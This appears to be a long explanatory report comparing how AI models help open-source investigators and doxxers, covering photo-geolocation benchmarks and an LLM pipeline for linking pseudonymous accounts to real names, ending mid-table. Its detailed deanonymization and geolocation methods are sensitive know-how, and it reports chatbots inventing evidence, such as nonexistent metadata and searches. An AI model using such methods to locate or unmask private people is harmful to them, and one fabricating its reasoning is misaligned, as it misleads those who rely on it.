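# How AI language models help both open-source investigators and doxxers

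## What open-source investigators and doxxers do

Open-source investigation establishes facts from material anyone can lawfully obtain, such as posts, photographs, satellite images and public records. Journalists and human rights groups use it to work out where a killing happened and who took part. Doxxing (also spelled "doxing") is revealing a person's identity, location or other personal details against their will, typically in a way that exposes them to harm. Both draw on the same skills, which are dual-use, meaning they can serve beneficial or harmful purposes. AI models can now do much of the work for investigators and doxxers alike. The companies that build the models have to decide which requests to answer, which is difficult because the two can send identical requests.

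### Open-source investigation

The United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), the closest thing the field has to a standard text. The protocol defines open source information as whatever any member of the public "can observe, purchase or request" without special legal status or unauthorized access. An open-source investigation uses such information to gather facts and evidence.

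A paid database counts as an open source if anyone can buy access, but a service that sells only to police or licensed private investigators does not. Information can be open without the consent of the people concerned. Hacked or leaked data, for example, technically counts once somebody has put it online, though law or ethics may restrict what an investigator does with it. Writing to a stranger to ask what he saw does not count, because the answer comes from a private exchange.

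The work consists of seven steps: collect, locate, date, connect, identify, verify and publish. The Berkeley Protocol divides it into six phases, from the first search to the final analysis, with reporting afterwards, and warns that the order is rarely linear.

A well-documented case shows most of the steps. In July 2018 a video began to circulate in which soldiers blindfold two women and two children and shoot them. Cameroon's government dismissed it as fake news and said that neither the rifles nor the camouflage matched its army's. *A master class in how to verify a video using digital tools* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2018) describes how BBC Africa Eye, an investigations team, checked the video. To find where it was filmed, the team started with the ridge on the horizon. A source in Cameroon thought it resembled one in the north of the country. Satellite imagery confirmed this, and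 the team then matched trees, roads and buildings in the video to a town near the Nigerian border.

The team then worked out when the video was filmed. One building in it has walls around it that were still missing from satellite images in November 2014. Another building stood in the area until some time after February 2016. That left a window of more than a year, which the soldiers' shadows narrowed to the days between 20 March and 5 April 2015. The team also looked into who the perpetrators were. It found that some of Cameroon's soldiers do carry that model of rifle, and that soldiers in the region had posted pictures of themselves in the same camouflage. *Case Study*, a teaching page on the investigation, adds that social media profiles helped to confirm the perpetrators' identity. A month before the BBC published, the government reversed its position and announced the arrest of seven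 members of the military.

Connecting matters most when there are many videos. In October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a Sudanese militia, took the city of El Fasher, and its fighters filmed much of what they did there. For Lighthouse Reports' *The Killing Fields of El Fasher*, reporters from three outlets collected and archived dozens of these clips. Archiving is urgent because platforms tend to delete graphic footage, which is often the best evidence. The Centre for Information Resilience's *El Fasher A Timeline of Violence Following the RSF Takeover* (2026) compared footage from three days and found the same commanders and fighters repeatedly in verified clips, which tied senior leaders to particular operations, detention sites and executions.

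BBC's *New videos show executions after militia takes key Sudan city* describes many clips from outside El Fasher as difficult to locate because they show almost no landmarks. When an investigator does locate a video, a second group can check the result. Human Rights Watch, for example, confirmed the site of one El Fasher video that an independent investigator had located first.

### Doxxing

The word "doxxing" comes from the outlaw hacker culture of the 1990s, where "dropping dox" (documents) on a rival meant revealing who he was, as revenge. Researchers rely on the definition by the philosopher David Douglas, whose *Doxing* (2016) describes the practice as the intentional public release of personal information about an individual onto the internet by a third party, "often" to humiliate, threaten, intimidate or punish that person. The word "often" means the definition also covers people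 who bear their subject no malice, including journalists.

In his account, a doxxer must also connect one kind of knowledge about a person to another, such as a pseudonym to a legal name or a name to an address, in a way that others can verify. Posting a photograph of someone wearing a pink tutu to a funeral would therefore be a form of doxxing, while telling a friend about it would be gossip.

Douglas sorts the practice into three kinds, a scheme that *Doxxing*, a scoping review of the research, rates as the most sophisticated available.

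- Deanonymizing doxxing takes away anonymity. The usual example is publishing the legal name behind a pseudonym.
- Targeting doxxing reveals where someone can be found in person, such as a home address. What follows ranges from unwanted pizzas to "swatting", a hoax emergency call that sends armed police to the door.
- Delegitimizing doxxing reveals discreditable or intimate facts in order to destroy a person's credibility. Former lovers who post explicit photographs belong here.

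One kind of doxxing tends to lead to another. A name makes an address easier to find, and Douglas observes that targeting gives a harasser the means to act on the supposed motive that delegitimizing provides.

The first step is research, which Douglas calls building a dossier. Governments and companies once did most of this research, but he writes that the internet opened it to almost anyone with the desire and the time.

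### The same steps, by other people

Apart from publication, people who build dossiers do the same work as investigators. In 2019 Tokyo police arrested a man on suspicion of stalking and injuring a young pop performer. According to Japanese press reports cited in Euronews' *Stalker studied pop idol's pupil images to find her location, police say* (2019), he identified the station she used from reflections in her eyes in photographs she had posted, then found her home from other pictures. The BBC used the ridge in the same way. In each case, someone matched a place to a background detail that the person behind the camera had not thought about.

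Nor was it a freak case. STV News' *Social media warning after woman stalked from online posts* (2026) concerns a stranger who came across a Glasgow woman's photograph, stood outside her workplace, and mapped where she walked her dog from the pictures she had shared. *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026), by a former teacher of open-source reporting at Berkeley, concedes the point outright: people could stalk, harass or impersonate someone with the profession's own tools and methods. (OSINT is short for open-source intelligence.)

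Professional investigators keep records, test rival explanations and ask colleagues to check their work. A stalker only has to be accurate enough to find the person, and some doxxers check nothing. But a chatbot that receives a photograph and a question has little evidence of how carefully the user works.

A hypothetical researcher at a human rights organisation has a forty-second video of an alleged war crime, in which armed men shoot prisoners beside a road, with a hill and a water tower behind them. She first needs to find the location, so that she can pull the right satellite images for the date and work out which unit held that road. Another hypothetical user is a man whose former partner has cut off contact with him. She has posted a holiday photograph of a balcony with a harbour below, and he wants to use it to find out where she is.

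Investigators and doxxers both upload an image that contains no name and ask where it was taken. A doxxer who already knows his target has the easier task, because he can skip the steps of connecting information and identifying the person. In April 2025, users of an ordinary chatbot noticed that it could locate a wide range of photographs. PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* (2025) pointed out that a stalker can use the location of a holiday picture without any other information.

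### Four ways of telling them apart

The kind of information sought is not enough to tell investigators from doxxers. The two invented users, for example, both want a location. From 1997, a website called the Nuremberg Files listed American doctors who performed abortions, with personal details of the doctors and their families. Some of this information was already public, particularly the addresses of clinics. Douglas still classes the site as targeting doxxing because its makers presented the information in a way that encouraged harassment. Patients need clinic addresses, so a list of forbidden facts would be unlikely to include them.

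Purpose is closer to what people object to in doxxing. The Berkeley Protocol's summary includes a purpose when it describes open-source investigations as inquiries into "alleged wrongdoing". But many doxxers also set out to expose wrongdoing, and some of them are right. In 2012 the blog Gawker named a Reddit moderator who had run forums for voyeuristic pictures of women and for photographs of girls under the age of consent. He admitted it and lost his job. Douglas argues that the public's interest in resisting hate speech partly supports unmasking him, but worries that this can become vigilantism and notes that Reddit could have removed the material instead. *Doxing as Audience Vigilantism against Hate Speech* goes further and defends some unmasking of people who engage in hate speech, but not the release of every kind of personal detail.

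People also claim purposes they do not have. Defenders of GamerGate, a harassment campaign against women in the games industry, said they were exposing corruption in games journalism, but the journalist they accused had never reviewed the game in question.

A third test is whether the person sought is an official or soldier, who may expect scrutiny, or a private person, who may not. Soldiers are a hard case because their status is the same whether an investigator identifies them so that a court can try them or someone else identifies them so that strangers can frighten their families. *Doxing* (Molas, 2025), a literature review with interviews, discusses earlier work on Ukraine's doxxing of Russian soldiers and adds evidence that pro-Russian combatants have doxxed people on the Ukrainian side, including some abroad.

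The test is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody knows who is behind a pseudonym until the search is over. *Newsweek* searched for the creator of Bitcoin, a figure of real public interest, and named a man who has consistently denied being him. The article made the man widely known, whether or not it was right.

The remaining test is publication, which Douglas's definition requires. It fails for the people who most need protecting. The report on the Tokyo arrest doesn't mention the suspect publishing anything, and he had no need to, since police suspected him of jumping on the woman from behind and groping her. The man with the holiday photograph would not post his findings either. Neither man is a doxxer in Douglas's sense, so a rule against doxxing as he defines it would not cover either of them. The test would also cover journalists, whom it should exempt, because they publish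 their findings. Some human rights investigators, by contrast, write reports only for internal use, which OHCHR's protocol provides for alongside public ones.

Of the four, purpose tracks the wrong most closely. It is also the hardest to read off a photograph.

### What the AI models do

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Its developers train it on many pictures and words together, so that it learns to associate a style of road marking or a type of roof with the places where these occur. Given a still from the researcher's video, it can suggest a region and list the features that point there. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and can use tools such as web search. It runs a query, uses the results to choose the next one, and continues until it has an answer or stops without one. A vision-language model set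 up as an agent can guess where the hill and the water tower are, then look for other pictures of that water tower and drop the guess if they do not match.

How good such a system is at identifying people takes two numbers to express. Suppose that ten people post under pseudonyms, and that each has left enough in public for a skilled researcher to identify them. A model offers names for four of the ten and declines to guess at the other six. Three of the four names are right. Its precision, the share of the identifications made that are correct, is three out of four, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the people who could be identified that are correctly identified, is three out of ten, or 30%. (Had two of the ten left no usable trace, only eight would count for recall, and it would be three out of eight.)

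If the model instead guesses at all ten and gets five right, recall rises to 50% and precision falls to 50%. Five people lose their anonymity instead of three. The other five names are wrong, up from one, and each may belong to a stranger who had nothing to do with the account. A researcher preparing a war crimes file would choose the first setting, since a single false name can discredit the file and endanger the person named. Someone who wants to frighten as many of the ten as possible might well prefer the second.

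## Finding where a photograph was taken

An investigator with a video and a doxxer with a holiday photograph both need geolocation, which means using what a picture shows to work out where it was taken. Phones often save coordinates in the image file, but many platforms remove them when a user uploads a photograph, so usually only the picture itself is left to work from.

### How a model locates an image

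GeoGuessr is an online game that shows players a Google Street View scene and asks where it is. Radu Casapu, who won its world championship in 2025, told Georgia Tech (2026) that he starts with roads and electricity poles, which often stay the same across a whole country, then looks at vegetation and architecture. In one scene, a red, hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. Trees that looked like eucalyptus narrowed the location to northern Portugal or Galicia, in northwestern Spain. The flat, wide signposts, which are common in Spain but not in Portugal, pointed to Galicia.

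James Hays, now a professor at Georgia Tech, introduced the first machine-learning method for locating photographs in 2008. It compared a photograph with a large collection of pictures whose coordinates were known and looked for the most similar one. Later systems divided the globe into cells and trained a neural network to pick the likeliest cell. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* that small cells give a more precise location, but many of them contain hardly any photographs to learn from. These systems also give the user a location without explaining why they chose it.

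Reverse image search looks for copies of a picture rather than working out where it was taken. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) explains that the search engine reduces the picture to a kind of fingerprint, made from its colours, shapes and textures, and looks for a match in its database. This works well for a news photograph that many sites have reprinted, but is much less useful for a clip first posted this morning or the view from a hotel balcony.

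A vision-language model can try to locate a photograph that has never been online, because it has learned to associate scripts, roofs and road markings with places. In *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang and Cheng (2025) tested eight models on Street View panoramas from in and around the world's most populous cities, and studied how the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, explained its answers. In one panorama, the model read the words "KHUSUS INAP" and "KELUAR", which pointed to Indonesia or Malaysia. It then used the name "GAMBIR", a railway company's logo and a distant monument to narrow the location to a particular station in Jakarta.

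Building style was the most common clue, coming up for 97% of the images. Stations, bus stops and airports were the most useful clues and were associated with the smallest location errors, followed by visible writing. Vehicles came up least, partly because Street View blurs number plates, and were associated with large errors.

Gemini placed 49% of the panoramas within a kilometre of the right spot, but its average error was 141 kilometres because a minority of guesses were very far off. Zhang and Cheng suspect that the model depends on finding one decisive clue. If it recognises a station, its answer is nearly exact. If it has only a style of building to go on, it can guess the wrong continent, since Spanish colonial architecture fits Mexico City, Lima and Madrid equally well. The style would give it no reason to guess a field 200 kilometres outside Mexico City, so medium-sized errors are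 rare.

All of this is based on what the model wrote about its own reasoning, and Hays distrusts such accounts. He thinks models recognise a scene as, say, Italy for many reasons at once, and then produce evidence to support the answer, some of it in the picture and some invented.

An AI agent can enlarge part of a photograph, search the web for what it finds there and compare the results with the original. heise online's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely* describes a 2025 trial of OpenAI's o4-mini. The model recognised a striking mountain lake immediately. It spent about a minute and a half zooming in on details of an ordinary German residential street with no signs, then named the wrong place.

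Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built an agent in *GEO-Detective* to find out how much these extra steps add to the privacy risk. It first scores how hard a picture is to locate. Every picture starts with 50 points; a landmark adds 30, plentiful text adds 20, and an indoor scene subtracts 10. Harder pictures get more tools, including cropping and a reverse image search that submits the picture itself rather than a description. If the answer is incomplete or poorly supported, the agent tries another approach.

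GEO-Detective running on OpenAI's o3 was slightly more accurate than o3 alone on photographs rated "difficult". It identified the right country for 40.1% of them, against 35.5%, and the right city for 11.7%, against 9.7%. On moderately hard photographs it did slightly worse than o3 alone, since a search can return similar-looking but unrelated scenes.

The biggest change was in how often the model answered. On difficult photographs, o3 alone answered "unknown" 45.8% of the time, and the agent only 22.6%. The agent identified the correct country in slightly more of these photographs, but when it named a country, it was right only about 52% of the time, compared with about 65% for o3 alone, assuming that "unknown" meant no country either.

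### Bellingcat's tests from 2023 to 2025

Bellingcat, an open-source investigative group, has tested chatbots' ability to locate photographs since 2023. The first test, described in *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?*, went badly. Dennis Kovtun gave Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard photographs from Edmonton and Ottawa, along with the city and date, and asked for coordinates.

Bing placed a photograph of Edmonton's City Hall at a bridge that isn't in the picture. It found the right building only after Kovtun described the pyramid-shaped roof. When shown a clear picture of the Canadian public broadcaster's logo, it suggested the logo was Stack Overflow's or Netflix's.

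For a photo taken in Ottawa, Bing gave coordinates that were only a few hundred metres off, but it made up the supporting evidence. It cited camera settings that were not in the file, a street sign that was not in the picture and a link to a photo album that did not exist. Bing already had the city and chose a spot near its most famous landmark, so the small error is weak evidence that it can work out a location from what a photo shows.

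Eliot Higgins, the founder of Bellingcat, said the models had improved dramatically by April 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He compared the change to swapping a hand whisk for an electric one, which does the job faster but still leaves the cook to check the result.

In the much larger June 2025 trial, Bellingcat's staff ran 20 models on 25 of their own unpublished travel photographs, 500 tests in all, and compared the results with those from Google Lens, a reverse image search tool. The photographs came from every continent, and some had no obvious features such as signs or distinctive buildings. OpenAI's o4-mini-high performed best, but only a few ChatGPT models beat Google Lens, and not by much, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025).

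Two months later, Bellingcat repeated the trial with 24 models in *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. It dropped five of the original 25 photographs because it had since published them. It scored each answer from 0, for no attempt, to 10, for an accurate and specific place such as a neighbourhood or a trail. Google AI Mode, a chatbot built into Google's search engine, scored highest.

OpenAI's GPT-5 did considerably worse than the older o4-mini-high at locating photographs. Given a photograph of a city street with skyscrapers behind it, o4-mini-high named the street, while GPT-5 in "Thinking" mode named the wrong country. OpenAI had meanwhile removed o4-mini-high from its menu, so researchers could no longer use the better model.

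A photograph of a beach hotel at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel just beyond the dunes, shows how such mistakes happen. In June most models correctly named the country but not the town. The wheel led many to answer Scheveningen, a better-known resort some 20 kilometres down the coast that also has one. Scheveningen's wheel stands on a pier, but the models didn't use the dunes in the photograph to rule it out. In August GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro did worse, choosing a beach in France. Only AI Mode named Noordwijk.

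### Easy pictures and hard ones

Bellingcat's sets of photographs were too small to show which kinds of picture reveal where they were taken. Grainge and colleagues tested 25 models, also from 2025 and earlier, on four much larger sets. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, came within a kilometre for 61% of the images in a set made to resemble social media posts. On two sets of Flickr photographs, it did so for 23% and 19%. On street-level scenes from 225 countries and territories, it came within 100 kilometres only 11.6% of the time.

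Grainge and colleagues conclude that the models do best on places where people live and take pictures of each other, rather than on the broader scenes that matter for uses such as disaster response. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, from the same research project, accepts that geolocation may help investigative journalism but focuses mainly on the risks, including doxxing, covert surveillance and threats aimed at women.

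A simpler explanation for the 61% is that roughly 85% of the images in that set contain text, and a model that can read a shop sign can easily locate a picture, whoever took it. Zhang and Cheng's result supports this. Their Street View scenes came from cities and showed all four directions, which gave Gemini 2.5 Pro plenty of text to read, and it placed nearly half of them within a kilometre. So legible detail probably matters more than whether a picture comes from social media or Street View.

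The result is much the same for investigators and doxxers, though. Holiday pictures are full of restaurants and street names. Footage of killings often has few such clues, which is why the BBC had trouble locating many of the El Fasher clips.

Low scores can also understate a model's ability. In Grainge and colleagues' test, o4-mini gave no usable answer 61% of the time, largely because it refused, and it located only 24% of the social-media-like images to within a kilometre. Yet a version of the same model had won Bellingcat's June trial.

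An investigator has to know when a news photograph was taken as well as where. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, at Columbia University, gave seven chatbots ten published pictures by professional photojournalists and asked for the place, the date and the photographer. Only 14 of 280 answers got all three right. The chatbots did best on the place and worst on the photographer. A fact-checker could have found all three reasonably quickly with a reverse image search.

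Most of the chatbots went wrong because they described the picture in words and then searched for those words. One mistook a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine, since "partially collapsed ceiling" describes both. Perplexity correctly identified a photograph of the 2024 Valencia floods from a Spanish number plate, the style of the buildings and the muddy brown water. Grok identified much the same clues in the photograph, but also a passer-by's "Venice Beach" shirt, and gave the location as Venice.

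The chatbots answered 14 of the Tow Center's 280 questions correctly, but a database is the best tool for those questions, so the score understates how well the chatbots could locate a new picture. Most of them found the exact spot where a photograph of a line of Los Angeles police was taken by reading out-of-focus signs in the background.

### Tests of 2026 models

In *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* (April 2026), Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues tested models on 100 photographs from their own and their acquaintances' collections, nearly all from Europe. None had been online, so no model could have memorised them. Gemini 3 Pro named the right country for at least 90% and the exact position for up to 66%, though "exact" could mean the right city. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the district in a Copenhagen street scene from a mural in Danish and a shop sign. But it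 placed a small Sicilian harbour in Lebanon on one attempt and in Crete on another, after giving too much weight to palm trees, an arched building and the number on a boat.

*Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the largest of these tests, in which models tried to locate 6,000 Flickr photographs without any tools. Claude Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometres and came within one kilometre for 23.7% of the photographs. Mythos 5 was close behind, at 47 kilometres and 23.1%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, both had median errors of about 385 kilometres, but Kimi came within one kilometre for 16.7% of the photographs, compared with 9.9% for Sonnet.

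Famous lookalikes still misled some models. Mythos 5 correctly placed a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town, but two other Claude models focused on a better-known Stags Head in New Zealand and chose Wellington and Melbourne.

Anthropic concluded that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities" at locating outdoor photographs. It based this on a comparison with GeoGuessr players in the top 0.01%, whose median error in an earlier study was 151 kilometres. But the players saw different pictures and, unlike the models, could look around and move through the scene.

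Bellingcat responded with a harder test. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) gave each model 52 unpublished photographs and asked for one set of coordinates for each. Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, and under some conditions narrowed down a location faster than a person could. The leading models placed more than half of the photographs within 25 kilometres of where they were taken, and several placed at least ten within one kilometre. None came close to finding the exact spot every time.

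Part of the disagreement over how good the models are comes from the scoring. The usual GeoGuessr formula gives

score = 5,000 × exp(−10*d* / *D*),

where *d* is the error in kilometres and *D*, for a world map, is about 14,917. Mistaking Noordwijk for Scheveningen would still earn more than 4,900 points out of 5,000. An error of 500 metres and an error of five kilometres differ by about 15 points. Postma and Ramalho therefore added a logarithmic score, in which going from five kilometres to 500 metres counts for as much as going from 500 kilometres to 50.

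In *GeoGuesser Bench*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as agents that could turn, zoom and walk through Street View. On 42 rounds from world championship finals, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, while the better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770. Those scores correspond to guesses roughly 207 and 70 kilometres from the true location.

The comparison is rough because the players and agents worked under different conditions. The players had one minute and a map to click on, while the agents had up to 40 steps and no map. Taking the better of two human guesses also overstates human performance. Mao and colleagues did not test the Mythos models. Casapu thinks that perhaps a handful of players can still beat the best models, which fits both sets of results.

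The best agent, Opus 4.8, scored higher when it could turn and zoom but not move (4,646 points) than when it could also walk around. Web search raised the championship scores of seven of the 13 models, mostly by getting hesitant ones to give an answer, but one model used up its steps on searching and scored zero in every round.

When asked to name a place instead of giving coordinates, the five strongest models got the country right in 81–89% of cases and the street right in 27–45%. The street figures are imprecise because there were only eleven street questions, but the drop is too large to be explained by the small sample.

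The table sets out how often the best models came within a kilometre.

| Test | Pictures | Best result | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grainge and colleagues | Resembling social media posts, mostly with text | GPT-4.1 | 61% |
| Grainge and colleagues | 3,000 from Flickr | GPT-4.1 | 19% |
| Zhang and Cheng | 300 Street View panoramas from large cities | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% |
| Anthropic | 6,000 from Flickr | Claude Mythos Preview | 24% |
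| Postma and Ramalho | 52 unpublished, chosen to be hard | Several models | At least 19% |

The two Flickr results are surprisingly close for models released about a year apart. This is weak evidence because the sets of photographs differ, but it suggests that many photographs do not contain enough information to identify the exact spot. A better model gets the region right more often, but it cannot be more precise than the clues in the photograph allow.

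### Who can live with a wrong answer

The models are best at identifying the country, which the researcher probably already knows. She needs the exact stretch of road. An answer that is right to within 25 kilometres leaves her with nearly 2,000 square kilometres to search. That is still far less than a whole country, and she can find the spot as the BBC's team did with its ridge, by checking whether the hill, the water tower and the bend in the road match the imagery.

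An investigator can check a location that a model suggests without trusting the model's reasons, for example by looking at whether there is a water tower below the hill at those coordinates. But other people also have to be able to follow how she reached her conclusion, and the models are weak in this respect.

In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) had Casapu and two other top players write down their reasons for locating 500 scenes, then compared the models' reasons with theirs. The best model named the right country 91% of the time, close to the champion's 97%. They scored the reasons out of 100, combining precision (how much of a model's evidence matches an expert's) with recall (how much of the expert's evidence the model found). The best model scored 44, while the experts averaged 57 when compared with one another, since people pick different clues. A language model that knew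 the location but made up its evidence without seeing the picture scored 18, and some small open models did little better.

Invented evidence is a hazard for the researcher. The Tow Center tested Microsoft's Copilot on a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar. Copilot claimed to have examined the photograph's metadata, run searches on three engines and analysed the position of the sun, and it concluded that John Smith had taken the picture in Moscow. If the researcher copied a paragraph like that into a war crimes file, a defence lawyer could use it to discredit the rest of the file. Postma and Ramalho make a similar point about their own organisation, whose reputation depends on getting the exact place right, and about armies, for whom a wrong location can lead to deaths.

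The man with the holiday photograph doesn't have to convince anyone. He may already know the city or island, the kind of hotel his former partner likes and who she travels with, and he can include those details in his request. Zhang and Cheng describe an earlier experiment in which contextual clues made a model's guesses about personal photographs more accurate. On a coast he knows, a radius of 25 kilometres may contain only two or three harbours, and he can check each one by looking at the balconies from the quay.

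He may also have more than one picture. Mythos Preview came within a kilometre on 24% of the photographs in Anthropic's set. At that rate, if each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success with four photographs from the same hotel would be 1 − 0.76⁴, or about 67%. The real figure would be lower, because pictures of the same bay tend to lack the same clues. He would not know which of the four answers was right, but he could visit all four places.

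If a man uses a model to find a woman from a photograph and it guesses wrong, he wastes a journey and may miss the chance to find her before she goes home. A stranger could suffer more if he turns up at their door convinced that she is inside. Neither risk gives him much reason to check the model's work before he sets out.

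## Linking pseudonymous accounts to real people

To find out who runs a pseudonymous account, such as a profile that posts execution videos under a nickname, an investigator needs record linkage, which means deciding whether two records or accounts belong to the same person. If one of them carries a real name, linking them also deanonymizes the other. A doxxer who wants the legal name behind a pseudonym needs the same link.

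Researchers have known for decades that linking a pseudonymous account to a real person takes very few facts. Around 2000, Latanya Sweeney showed that zip code, date of birth and gender single out about 87% of people in the United States. Netflix later released a large set of film ratings without names for the Netflix Prize competition, and Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some of them to public profiles on IMDb, a film website. Their program compared films, ratings and dates, gave rarely watched films more weight, and accepted the best match only if it scored clearly higher than the second best. Both results needed structured data, meaning tables whose columns a program can compare. Forum posts lack that structure, so somebody had to read them, and skilled investigators saved that effort for important targets.

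### From posts to a name in four stages

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to read online accounts and link those that belong to the same person. Given one account and a pool of candidates, it either picks a likely match or makes no guess. It has four stages: extract, search, reason and calibrate.

In the extraction step, a language model reads an account's posts and writes a short profile of the author, such as "a dentist in Leeds who keeps bees". In one version, a cheaper model first removes comments that reveal nothing about their author.

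To search, the system turns each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Embeddings can be compared very quickly, so the system checks a profile against the whole pool and keeps the closest 15 to 100 candidates, depending on the test. The right person is usually on this shortlist but often not at the top. Among 10,000 Reddit profiles, the true match ranked first about 60% of the time and in the top 15 about 80% of the time.

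A language model then reasons about the shortlist and picks the most likely match. In some tests, a stronger model checks the choice. Lermen and colleagues illustrate this step with an invented film. Two accounts that rate it highly may have nothing else in common, but if both also praise the same actor, rooftop scene and neon lighting, they probably belong to one person.

The system calibrates by giving each proposed match a confidence score and reporting only matches that score above a threshold. A higher threshold raises precision but lowers recall. In the largest Reddit test, the scores came from a tournament in which a model compared two proposed matches at a time and chose the more plausible one. A tournament needs a large batch of targets, so it doesn't help someone looking for one person.

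Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI providers could spot people using models to link pseudonymous accounts to real people, because each stage on its own looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

### Hacker News, LinkedIn and Reddit

In a simpler test without the four stages, the team took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose biographies linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and usernames, but kept institutions, interests and the names of colleagues. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person.

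The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for 86, which leaves one user unaccounted for. About 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

It did worse on Reddit. It identified 13 of 25 academics, with five wrong names, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for résumé feedback in a software careers forum, with one wrong name. Many people in the careers forum had written only about general software topics, so little was left to search for once the team removed the direct identifiers.

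All of these people had already revealed who they were, so the team also tested the agent on people who had been promised some privacy. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with names and some other details removed. The agent tried to identify the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and it proposed 11 names. The researchers checked these by hand and judged nine to be right. In the other two cases, something in the transcript contradicted the named scientist's academic profile.

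Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the nine identifications. Tianshi Li, of Northeastern University, had earlier identified six scientists in the same interviews by matching their projects to published papers. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also report six in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, but they cannot tell whether these are the same six. The similar results make it likely that some of the scientists are identifiable, but all three teams used their own judgment to decide what counted as a match.

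The four-stage system let Lermen and colleagues run a much larger test, in which they looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A stalker who knows his target's name and wants to find her pseudonymous account would search in this direction. At 99% precision, the system found 45.1% of the profile owners' accounts. (The paper's discussion of pool size gives 33.0% for the same pool and precision, without explaining the difference.) The embedding search alone found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from having a model read the shortlist.

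An adapted version of the Netflix attack found 0.1%. The gap is large, but Narayanan and Shmatikov designed their method for ratings, and here it had to use a list of 332 attributes, such as programming languages and cities, that a language model had extracted from people's posts. Ko and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on the Netflix data itself. They gave AI agents a few of one user's ratings, with some of the stars and dates altered, and asked which of 1,000 anonymous records belonged to that user.

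Given eight ratings, the 2008 method was right at least 98% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 99% of the time. Given only two, GPT-5 was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% or 60.2% for the 2008 method, depending on how much it allowed the dates to differ. Claude 4.5 was right 53.3% of the time, no better than the 2008 method. With tables, then, language models help mainly when there is very little information, and not every model helps. The larger change is that language models can also work from prose.

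Ko and colleagues also used the search histories that AOL, an internet company, released in 2006 with numbers in place of names. They picked 40 histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or unusual interests, and left out any in which people had searched for their own names. From these, a web-searching agent produced ten identities that the researchers could corroborate. Because the histories were hand-picked, this result is weak evidence of how many AOL users are identifiable. Identifying a user also links that person to any searches they made about illness, debt or divorce.

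Models sometimes link a person's records without being asked to identify anyone. In another experiment, Ko and colleagues gave models two tables of ten people, with one person in common, and asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the person who appeared in both tables in 70–80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in at most 25%.

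Accounts are much easier to link when people post more. Lermen and colleagues studied 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in both a large general forum and smaller specialist ones, and tried to match each user's activity across the two using only their opinions about films. At 90% precision, the system linked 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more in both.

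When the researchers instead split Reddit users' comments by date, with a one-year gap, they could use everything people had written. The system linked 67.3% of the older halves to the right newer half at 90% precision, and 38.4% at 99%. The task resembles finding someone who has abandoned one account and opened another, perhaps to escape the person searching. The result probably overstates how well the system would do in that case, because someone who starts again to hide would take more care than someone who simply kept posting.

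### When the person is not in the pool

Finding someone gets harder as the pool of candidates grows, though more slowly than one might expect. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to their results and extrapolated it to 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. On that line, recall drops by about nine percentage points each time the pool becomes ten times larger. A similar extrapolation for the date-split Reddit accounts gives about 35% for a million. The researchers warn that the errors could be large.

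The tests described so far are generous in another way, because everyone the matching system looked for was in the pool. In practice, many forum users have no LinkedIn page, and the system should decline to name anyone for them. How often it fails to do so has a large effect on precision, which Lermen and colleagues express as

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR).

Here π is the share of the people sought who are in the pool (the findable people). The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of findable people whom the system matches correctly. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of findable people whom it matches to the wrong person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of unfindable people for whom it returns any match.

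Suppose someone runs a matching system on 10,000 accounts. It matches 50% of findable people correctly and 3% wrongly, and it gives a match for 2% of unfindable people. These rates are invented for illustration.

| People sought who are in the pool | Correct names | Wrong names for findable people | Wrong names for unfindable people | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,000 | 300 | 0 | 94% |
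| 1 in 10 | 500 | 30 | 180 | 70% |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 3 | 198 | 20% |

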